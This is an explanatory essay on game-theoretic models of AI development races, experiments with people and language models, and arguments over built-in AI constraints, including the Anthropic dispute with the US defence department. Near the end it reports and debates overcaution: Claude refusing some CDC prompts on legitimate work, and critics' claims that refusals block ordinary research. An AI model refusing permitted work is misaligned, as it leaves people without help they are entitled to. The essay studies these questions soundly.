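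Uncertainty about a rival can also drive a race. Emery and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, in which the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the American government to delay for more calculations and tests. They say the government went ahead partly because it was unsure how far Germany had got.

### Splitting an industry among more firms

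*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety. Devoting more to speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while devoting more to safety lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

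This agrees with the five-team result above, although the two models reach it differently. In most markets, more competitors mean lower prices and better products. But Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, that competition can also give firms a reason to cut corners on safety when the reward for being first is enormous.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size below which firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI. In larger markets, firms still race to achieve it, although its expected value is negative even for the firm that succeeds.

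Suppose, for example, that a safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to its rival, and that building it carries a 30% chance of doom, in which case each firm loses 300. The winner's expected payoff is 70 from the prize minus 90 from the risk of doom, or −20, so both firms would prefer that nobody build AGI. But if one firm is sure that its rival will go ahead, it faces an expected loss of 90 even if it stays out. If it joins the race and has a 50% chance of winning, it gains an expected 35, which reduces the loss to 55. As Dziuda writes, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

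In the example, the chance of doom is 30% whether one firm races or two. If the second firm's entry raised that chance above 40%, that firm would do better by staying out.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the risk of doom when the market is below the critical size, because firms with something to gain spend part of the extra on safety, but it raises the risk when the market is above that size. A limit on computing power could therefore lower the risk in a crowded industry but raise it in one with few firms.

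Consolidation directly reduces the pressure, and Dziuda suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A firm that can convincingly commit to slower, safer work may lead its rivals to slow down too, which can leave them all better off. A public project that puts safety before speed could have a similar effect on private firms. The economists claim only that such policies improve welfare in some environments. Merging AI companies would also concentrate a lot of power, so it could still be a bad idea even if it made the race safer.

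Bueno de Mesquita thinks the model also helps explain why some executives warn about AI and call for regulation while investing billions in building it. A rule that binds every competing builder reduces the pressure to give up safety to keep pace. An executive can sincerely want such a rule and still see no advantage in slowing down alone.

### When a shared catastrophe cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a disaster, however large, may have no effect on the decision to move first. In his model, which he first circulated in December 2025, two players are each ready to deploy an AGI. The leader pays an investment cost I and, if the AGI is safe, gains its value V. The follower gets a share S of that value, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The AGI is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, each player loses D.

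Take V = 30, π = 0.8, D = 100, I = 10 and S = 0.

| Choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Deploy first | 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −6 |
| Let the rival deploy first | −0.2 × 100 = −20 |

Deploying first loses money, but 14 less than following does. The expected disaster loss of 20 is in both rows, so it doesn't affect the difference. If D were 1,000, the payoffs would be −186 and −200, and the difference would still be 14.

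Tan derives two thresholds from this. Deploying first is better than following when

V > I/((1 − 2S)π)

which is 12.5 in the example and doesn't depend on D. Deploying is worthwhile in its own right only when

V > (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π)

which is 37.5. Between 12.5 and 37.5, each player deploys at an expected loss to keep the other from doing so first. Tan calls this the "suicide region". A worse disaster widens it: with D = 1,000 it runs from 12.5 to 262.5.

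He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a side that holds its fire can expect to survive as long as the other side does the same, and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In his AGI race, a builder that holds back is not protected, because its rival deploys anyway.

A builder who cares about safety may be quicker to deploy if it thinks its rival is careless. Suppose it puts its own chance of building a safe AGI at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7. With D = 100, deploying first reduces its expected disaster losses by 10, which Tan calls the saviour premium. That equals the investment cost in the example, so the builder would deploy an AGI of almost no commercial value to keep its rival from going first. The premium grows with D, so the more a builder fears a catastrophe, the sooner it deploys. Two builders can easily each believe they are the safer one, though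 at least one must be wrong.

This argument assumes that the rival is certain to deploy. Suppose instead that if the builder waits, its rival will also wait with probability q, in which case both get 0. The advantage of deploying first is then 14 − 20q, so waiting is better if q is above 70%. With D = 1,000, the advantage is 14 − 200q, so waiting is better if q is above 7%. A larger catastrophe therefore deters a builder that sees even a small chance that its rival will wait, and has no effect only if the builder sees no such chance.

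Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon with a similar implication. In that model, the players choose whether to race at all, and mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that his own model describes a race already under way. Whether a company can still influence its rivals at that stage depends on the company and its rivals, and can't be worked out from the algebra.

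For a race that has reached this point, Tan proposes making the two rows of the table differ. A regulator could require a deposit before deployment, which the leader would forfeit by deploying without independent safety certification. Or the leader could agree in advance to share the prize. With the numbers above, promising the follower 40% would make both players wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two of them together. A deposit would have to be 2D, or twice the cost of global ruin, to achieve the same result, and Tan concedes that no company or country could post that much. A smaller deposit would still narrow the region.

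### How much of the race is about winning?

In these models, a builder rushes both because it wants the prize and because it ignores the part of the risk that falls on others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate these two reasons. His scenario follows three companies from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they get there in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and a 4.1% chance under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff.

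If the contest for the prize is removed first, more than 90% of the gap between those two probabilities closes. But the figure depends on the order, and averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. That average falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

The numbers describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of the contest until companies would choose to spend half their computing power on research. The contest therefore accounts for whatever part of the assumed speed the other forces don't explain. The split is still useful for thinking about remedies. Making a company pay for the harm it causes doesn't make the prize less tempting, and sharing the prize still leaves outsiders exposed to harm.

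### Which assumptions matter most?

The models all assume that safety and speed compete. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states flatly that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier. That is plausible, but the size of the difference matters a great deal. Suppose each unit of safety in the Armstrong model costs k units of score instead of one. A small cut then raises the chance of winning by kε/μ, and the equilibrium becomes

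s = μ/(ken)

For five teams with e = 1 and μ = 1, the risk is 80% at k = 1 and 60% at k = 0.5. At k = 0.2 the risk disappears, and all five teams take full precautions even though they are bitter rivals. Making safety less burdensome can reduce the risk as much as having fewer or friendlier teams.

Measured alignment taxes suggest that k is small for some constraints, such as classifiers that add 1% to computing costs, and large for crude refusal training on reasoning models. Nobody has measured k for controlling a system much more capable than its builders, which is the case the race models are mainly about.

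In Gan's model, delay improves safety only because it gives researchers time to learn how to make later systems safer. Without that learning, a slower company can run more risk, since it spends longer operating systems that are already dangerous.

Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, whereas real companies can change theirs. A company that skimps on safety today may add precautions later if it notices in time that its systems are becoming dangerous. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that can either release a product at once or test it privately first. A firm that releases an unsafe product can withdraw it later, but the product will already have done harm, and the firm must pay for part of that harm.

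In Choi and colleagues' model, a large advantage from being first can still cause a race to the bottom. This is more likely when the two firms' technologies are similar, because a firm that finds its own product safe then expects its rival's to be safe too, and an early lead is worth more against a rival that stays in the market. But if private tests reveal little, a firm may wait for its rival to find out whether the product is dangerous, and fewer products then come out early than would be best for the two firms together. When the risk is high enough, neither releases early. Danger deters these firms because one that waits avoids the liability, whereas the follower in Tan's model suffers the disaster in full. Choi and colleagues' result fits accidents that a company can survive and correct, but it hardly applies to extinction. Other models let players adjust their speed continuously, and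 in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) two firms can both pause when neither is ahead.

The danger also depends on whose AI can cause harm. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's can. Emery and colleagues let the losers' systems add to the risk, and found that the race becomes more dangerous as that contribution grows. Losers tend to be the weaker teams, which take fewer precautions. And when overall safety depends on everyone's efforts, each team is tempted to rely on the others' precautions.

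The size of the prize may be the weakest assumption. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) grants that racing is the dominant strategy under the payoffs its advocates assume, but disputes those payoffs. It argues that racers may overestimate what winning would bring, and that racing makes their opponents more likely to race. In Armstrong's terms, builders who overestimate the prize act on too high a value of e. With two teams and μ = 1, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 50% to zero, so overestimating the prize could create all of the risk. The mistake is also hard to correct because nobody has yet won such a race.

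The algebra also does not show that people calculate like this. Laboratory experiments and the record of what companies have done can test whether they do.

### Doesn't an AI have to be safe to be useful?

Many engineers would object that the trade-off is imaginary, because an unsafe AI is a bad product. Constraints that protect the buyer do tend to pay for themselves, and people need more of that protection as they hand over more work to AI. The score c − s is wrong for these constraints, because a precaution that makes the product work better raises the score.

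Builders have more reason to add safeguards when a fault shows up before release, while they can still fix it and customers can still refuse to buy. The prospect of a disaster that makes the AI worthless is not enough. In Armstrong's model, an AI that causes a disaster is worth nothing to its builder, yet the teams still take the risk. If an agent deletes its user's files, testers will notice within days. But a system that handles millions of ordinary requests well and then helps one person make a pathogen is a useful product until that request arrives.

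*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that for many AI companies, the most obvious threat to survival is falling behind competitors, while liability for a catastrophe is rare and uncertain by comparison. A company can therefore face strong commercial pressure to fix everyday faults and still neglect the worst ones.

Some of what makes a model useful can also make it more dangerous. For example, InstructGPT was good at following instructions, including requests for toxic text.

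## Do people drop safety when they fall behind in a race?

Companies may decide how careful to be by copying whichever rival seems to be doing well, rather than by working out an equilibrium. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race on that assumption. In the model, careless players take over when the prize is near, but care can last when the prize is distant, because players can respond to a rival's safe conduct by acting safely themselves.

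### Near and distant prizes

In the model, two players develop AI over many rounds. A safe player pays a cost each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe player avoids that cost and moves at a higher speed, s, but a player who is unsafe in every round loses everything with probability p. Each round brings in some income, and whoever finishes first also wins a large prize.

Players are always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe player starts safe and then copies its rival's last move. Occasionally, a player compares its earnings with another player's and tends to adopt the other's strategy if the other earned more.

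A near prize is worth far more than the income from the rounds. Two safe players share it. Two unsafe players also share it, and get it s times sooner, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p. Safe play is therefore better for the pair when s(1 − p) is less than 1, or

p > 1 − 1/s

Safe play needs a higher risk than this to spread, because a safe player who meets an unsafe one gets none of the prize. Over one race against each kind of rival, a safe player wins half a prize in total and an unsafe player wins one and a half. After allowing for speed and risk, safe play earns more only when 3s(1 − p) is less than 1, or

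p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast, the two limits are 33% and 78%.

| Risk of losing everything | Better for the players | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

More competitors make it harder for safety to spread. An earlier paper on the model, *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), gives a formula for any number of teams. With five teams, the 78% limit rises to 94%, because one careless team can take the prize from all the careful ones.

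Conditional safety, which means starting safe and then copying the rival, doesn't help when the prize is near. Against a careless rival, a conditionally safe player loses ground in the first round, then matches the rival's speed but never catches up. When the prize is far off, income from the rounds matters more, and one bad round does little harm. Two conditionally safe players also stay safe with each other, even if no outsiders are checking. If outsiders are good at catching unsafe work, being safe is the better choice whatever the rival does.

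Han and colleagues point out that announcing that AGI is about to arrive could make developers less careful. The journal version, *To Regulate or Not* (2020), adds that believing there is a race can create one.

Because the model counts only what the racers earn, it also implies that regulators should allow careless play when the risk is below 33%. Han and colleagues got the same limits when the racers shared the losses among themselves, but a regulator who also counted harm to outsiders would want safe play at much lower risks.

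### Putting people in the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a version of this game on people. The results supported neither of their preregistered hypotheses. Players acted no more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their willingness to gamble did not predict how often they took risks. The findings in the paper's title came from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after seeing these results.

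Of the 471 people recruited online for the experiment, 340 finished. Each played a company in a race against one other person. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. Both players could see each other's past choices, progress and accumulated risk.

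A round also paid a small amount, in experimental units:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **You choose Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **You choose Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The winner then faced a possible setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race, while losers faced none. The probability of a setback was the group's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe.

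Unsafe pays more in any single round, but over a whole race the result depends on the risk. These are the expected earnings in a race of average length if each player makes the same choice throughout:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

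When the maximum setback risk is 10%, playing Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the game is a stag hunt, so each player does best by matching the rival. But players could also mix Safe and Unsafe moves within a race, which makes safety harder to sustain. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move wins the prize with a 10% setback risk, even when the maximum is 90%. That move raises expected earnings from 59 to about 99.

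From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60%, and 56.4% of the time when it was 90%. When unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the model by Han and colleagues predicts mostly unsafe play at 60% and mostly safe play at 90%. The experiment changed some of the model's rules, so it is not an exact test, but players did not shift toward safe play at the higher risk. No group raced for a distant prize, so the more hopeful half of the prediction is still untested.

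The researchers added the 10% group after a revised model suggested that lower risk would make a clearer difference. Those players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than players in the other groups. But 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. After the researchers controlled for nationality, other personal characteristics and the course of the race, the differences between risk levels were no longer significant.

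### Copying a rival, or catching up?

The exploratory analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people, all from the second round onwards. It estimates how the odds of choosing Unsafe vary with what had happened in the race so far.

| Predictor | Coefficient | Odds of Unsafe multiplied by | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe in the last round | 0.607 | 1.83 | 0.002 |
| Each step further ahead of the rival | −0.296 | 0.74 | 0.048 |
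| Player chose Unsafe in round one | 0.217 | 1.24 | Between 0.05 and 0.1 |

A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time chooses it about 65% of the time after the rival plays Unsafe. This estimate applies to players who had just chosen Safe and were in an average position in the race. It fits a long record of repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments in which people often copy their opponent's last move.

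The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers had preregistered a type of model that gives each pair its own baseline rate of unsafe play. In that type of model, the coefficient falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057). The larger figure may be partly due to pairs who were inclined to take risks from the start, but the smaller one may be too low, because two players who keep copying each other's carelessness also end up with a high baseline.

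The evidence that falling behind makes people careless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The coefficient of −0.296 applies only when both players had just chosen Safe. Excluding first-round choices shrinks it to −0.238, which is no longer significant. By contrast, the estimates for players who had just chosen Unsafe show that they were slightly more likely to choose it again when they were further ahead.

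This is hard to determine partly because Unsafe moves put people ahead. Habitual risk-takers therefore tend to be leaders, which could hide a real tendency to take risks when behind. The rules could also create such a tendency in players who don't mind losing. Only winners can suffer a setback, so a player too far behind to catch up can collect the higher Unsafe payments at no risk. A company losing an AI race has no such protection if its product causes an accident.

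Fernández Domingos and Han also built a new evolutionary model, which adds a strategy of starting Unsafe and then copying the rival. When players in the model readily copy whoever earns more, it predicts Unsafe play about 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three maximum risk levels, from lowest to highest. Its predictions come close to the human results only when players respond weakly to differences in earnings and often try strategies at random. People in the experiment reacted to one another, but they followed the payoffs much less closely than race models assume.

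### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, August 2026) compared seven language models with the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33% and GPT-5.4-nano at 54%.

Similar averages can come from very different behaviour. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, while GPT-5-nano chose it between 12% and 15% of the time at every risk level. The researchers grouped the races by their sequence of moves and found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, but every Claude Opus 5 race fell into one of two. The rival's last move was the best predictor of unsafe play for people and for Claude Sonnet 5, but it had almost no predictive value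 for GPT-5-nano.

Some of the models also played in groups of three to five. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading or tied for the lead, and 33% when in last place. GPT-5.4-nano chose it about 85% of the time regardless of its position. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of players rose from three to five, though each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races.

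It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time.

Describing a company's executive in the prompt as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. These results are therefore poor evidence about how people or companies would behave, but they show that the same payoffs can lead to almost any level of caution, depending on the model and its instructions.

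### From players to companies

People respond to what a rival does. This finding is the most likely to carry over to companies because it has the strongest support in the data and agrees with other experiments. If companies behave similarly, a builder that drops a safeguard makes its rivals more likely to drop theirs, and keeping it may lead them to do the same.

The 56% rate of unsafe play is weak evidence of how often companies would cut corners. In the experiment, only the player who took a risk could lose from it. People might be more careful if a mistake could hurt strangers, or less careful if strangers bore most of the loss. Players also had little money at stake, since they received £2 for taking part and could earn at most £5 more. A company could lose or gain far more.

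The players were anonymous and had no laws to follow, customers to keep or reputations to protect, all of which could make a company more careful than they were. The experiment also made unsafe development 50% faster, whereas some real safeguards take very little time or money. And a company's decisions pass through managers, engineers and investors, who may disagree about the risk.

The experiment does not test whether encouragement works, either. Nobody urged the players to be safe, and they could not make promises to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding commitments, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns to the game, which would bring it closer to the choices companies have.

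Players also learned their rival's choice at the end of every round. Companies can see when a competitor releases a model, but usually not how much testing it did first. They can therefore copy a competitor's speed more easily than its caution, unless builders let outsiders check their safety work and publish the findings.

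## What reasons are given for discouraging built-in constraints?

The best-known argument against urging builders to add constraints is that it puts careful builders at a disadvantage to those who ignore the advice. Critics also argue that a private company has no right to limit lawful uses, that constraints impose disputed values and block legitimate work, and that building ethical machines is a mistake or gives false comfort.

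### Handicapping the careful

The handicap argument has four premises:

1. Urging builders to add constraints changes the conduct only of builders who care.
2. The constraints slow those builders down or make their products less useful.
3. The race is close enough for this loss to change who wins.
4. The winner's AI largely determines what happens to everyone.

If all four are true, urging builders to adopt constraints makes it more likely that a careless builder decides the outcome. The argument therefore holds only if constraints slow builders significantly, the race is close, and there is no common rule, since a common rule would slow careless builders too. It has little force against a classifier that adds 1% to computing costs, or in a field with a clear leader.

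Even when those conditions hold, the advice may still do more good than harm. Suppose a careful builder has a chance w of winning without constraints, and loses d of that chance by adding them. If it wins, its AI causes a disaster with probability u without the constraints and v with them. A careless rival's AI causes one with probability r. The overall risk is

without constraints: wu + (1 − w)r

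with constraints: (w − d)v + (1 − w + d)r

Subtracting one from the other shows that the constraints lower the overall risk when

w(u − v) > d(r − v)

The left side is the benefit of having a safer AI if the careful builder wins. The right side is the harm from letting the rival win more often. With invented numbers, take w = 50%, v = 5% and r = 30%:

| Careful builder's disaster risk without constraints (u) | Loss in its chance of winning at which the advice starts to backfire |
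|---|---|
| 8% | 6 points |
| 20% | 30 points |
| 30%, the same as the rival's | 50 points, its whole chance |

The handicap argument is persuasive in the first row, where the builder is nearly as safe without the constraint, perhaps because its engineers are skilled and watch their systems closely. In the last row, advising the builder to include constraints can't raise the risk, because without them it is as dangerous as its rival and nobody gains if it wins. People who use the argument have to believe that the careful builder is safer for some reason other than the constraints they want it to drop.

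The calculation also treats the rival's conduct as fixed. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment tended to copy each other's last move. If rivals copy caution in the same way, r also falls and the advice works better.

Built-in constraints can lose a developer customers, as in Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War. In February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that his department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave the courts evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

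That supports the second premise, but much of the threatened loss came from government penalties rather than a buyer's ordinary preference for a rival product. The third premise has little support. Anthropic raised about $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. It might have raised more without the dispute, but it was clearly still competing.

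### Who may limit a lawful tool?

One argument against built-in constraints is that builders should not restrict lawful uses. In a free society, people may generally use a tool for anything the law allows. Legislatures and courts decide what the law allows, and voters can replace the legislators. A company that builds a limit into its product allows less than the law does, but nobody elected the company, and nobody can appeal its decision. Ordinary citizens can complain that they are being treated like children, and a government can add that a supplier is interfering with decisions that belong to elected officials.

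President Trump acted on a version of this view on 23 July 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers do not deliberately encode partisan or ideological judgments in its outputs, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks these terms and fails to correct the problem can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model.

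The order applies only to what the government buys, and it expresses reluctance to regulate how privately sold models should work. Builders who dislike its conditions can sell to other customers. The order also doesn't ask for unconstrained models, because a requirement to answer truthfully is itself a constraint. Its neutrality is open to dispute, because by singling out diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma to keep out, the administration has made a political judgment about which values count as political.

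### The defence department and Anthropic

In the 2026 dispute, the government went further and tried to punish a supplier as well as stop buying from it. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

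On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. At a meeting on 24 February he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise the department would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March.

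The clearest illustration of the department's case comes from Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. He told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of Anthropic's two limits. A commander who had to make that call during an operation would lose some control of it. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael said on CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a broader description than the two limits in the court record.

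The simplest reply is that a firm's refusal to sell for one purpose leaves the department free to buy from someone else or build its own system. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The reply depends on good alternatives being available. Hegseth himself said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and Freedom Bunker cites CNBC's report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. If only one or two companies could supply what an army needs, a refusal would come much closer to a veto.

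A builder may also know things about its product that the buyer does not. Anthropic objected that Claude could not yet operate autonomous weapons reliably, the kind of warning any manufacturer might give. It objected to mass surveillance partly on the grounds that AI makes possible forms of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. This second objection is a judgment about what the law should be, so the legitimacy argument applies to it more strongly. Even so, a citizen who thinks a law has gaps may refuse to help someone use them, and it's hard to see why a company shouldn't be allowed to do the same.

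### What the courts decided

The department had used two separate statutes to exclude Anthropic, so the company challenged them in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| **Date of decision** | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| **Statute** | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| **Who can pose the risk** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
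| **Bad motive required** | Yes | No |
| **Result** | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

The California court found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. But the court said nobody disputed that the department was free to choose its AI vendor. The ruling gives a company no right to a contract on its own terms.

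In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority, which held that the statute applies based on what a supplier does, whatever its reasons. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute also required malicious intent.

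The two disputed limits were contract terms. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing the limits. The appeals court nevertheless relied on the company's practice of building restrictions into Claude through training. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority held that such training "manipulates" the product's design and operation, which is enough to establish a supply chain risk under the statute.

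The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government might use the statute against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own words point to different threats. If the ruling stands, any builder that wants military work will have to consider that its constraints could lose it that market, which would strengthen the handicap argument.

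On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. At that point, the California court's permanent injunction and the other exclusion were both in force. The department could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but the appeals ruling did not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

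### Whose values, and whose requests?

People who think a company has every right to restrict its own product may still think the restrictions are bad. One objection is that many constraints contain moral or political judgments on which reasonable people disagree. A few companies supply the models most people use, so the judgments of a few hundred employees reach users in countries and communities that would have chosen differently. Refusals also block legitimate work, such as ordinary biological research.

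Executive Order 14319 gives examples of the first complaint, including an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers. In February 2026, Elon Musk accused Claude of hating several groups, including white people, Asians and men, IBTimes UK reports. His accusation is not a measurement of bias, and his Grok chatbot competes with Claude.

The second complaint has better evidence. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. The California court found no evidence that the agency was unhappy with the fix. But Steptoe reports that the D.C. Circuit cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, apparently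 the same incident, as evidence that the model might refuse to cooperate in a military operation. Public health researchers could wait for a fix, but a refusal in combat might lead to deaths before anyone could correct it.

Some critics conclude that developers should publish models with no refusals. In his essay *Uncensored Models* (2023), Eric Hartford, a software developer who releases such models, argues that no single culture should set the limits for everybody. He points out that refusals get in the way of legitimate work, such as writing a novel with evil characters, and that a program on a person's own computer should do what its owner wants. He also makes the engineering argument that each community can add its own values if the base model has no fixed ones.

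The general case for open models lends some support to Hartford's position, although developers often train open models to refuse some requests. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) says that one benefit of openness is that it spreads out decisions about acceptable model behaviour. It also argues that critics should measure marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do with search engines and other existing tools. For several kinds of misuse, the paper found too little research to estimate this extra harm.

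Hartford's proposal works well for constraints that protect or please the user. A school can add a filter for its pupils, and a novelist can do without one. The proposal works badly for constraints that protect outsiders, because the person choosing the constraint is the one it is meant to stop. Someone planning to make a nerve agent won't install a filter that blocks help with nerve agents. People also disagree much less about the morality of constraints that protect outsiders. Christians, Muslims and atheists may want different answers about marriage, but hardly any of them want a stranger to have instructions for mass murder.

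The evidence on marginal risk also goes out of date quickly, because each more capable model requires a new comparison. Developers can correct a refusal that proves too broad, but they cannot recall a published model from everyone who has copied it.

Leaving out deliberate constraints does not make a model neutral, because the builder still passes on whatever values the training data contained. As the California court noted, language models can reflect skewed or mistaken judgments in that data.

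### Should machines make moral judgments at all?

The philosophers Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins accept that machines should be safe but object to making them moral. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), they examine the case for building machines that can reason morally. Supporters argued that such machines were inevitable, would prevent harm and immoral use, would earn public trust, might reason about morality better than people do, and would teach us about human morality.

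Van Wynsberghe and Robbins find none of these reasons good enough. A machine can work in a morally serious setting without making moral decisions, as a hospital ventilator does. Safe design can usually prevent harm without requiring the machine to reason about right and wrong. Machines that did reason this way would also raise the question of whether they or the people behind them were responsible for the machines' actions. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins therefore put the burden of proof on supporters and argue that commercial development should stop until someone meets it.

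Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object to only some built-in constraints. The philosopher James Moor distinguished implicit ethical agents, which designers build to avoid bad outcomes, from explicit ones, which work out what is ethical for themselves. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents resembles the first kind. A language model trained to weigh a user's reasons against possible harm to others is closer to the second. On van Wynsberghe and Robbins's view, a builder should prefer the filter to the model.

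Several machine ethicists answered them point by point in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen and colleagues, 2019). Keeping a system away from moral decisions is harder with today's general-purpose assistants. A hospital can do it with a lifting robot by giving the robot only lifting to do. But people ask a chatbot whether to report a colleague, how to care for a dying parent, or how to frighten a former partner. Its builder cannot list these situations in advance, and both answering and refusing have moral consequences. The chatbot needs some way to treat these cases differently, whether or not anyone calls it moral reasoning.

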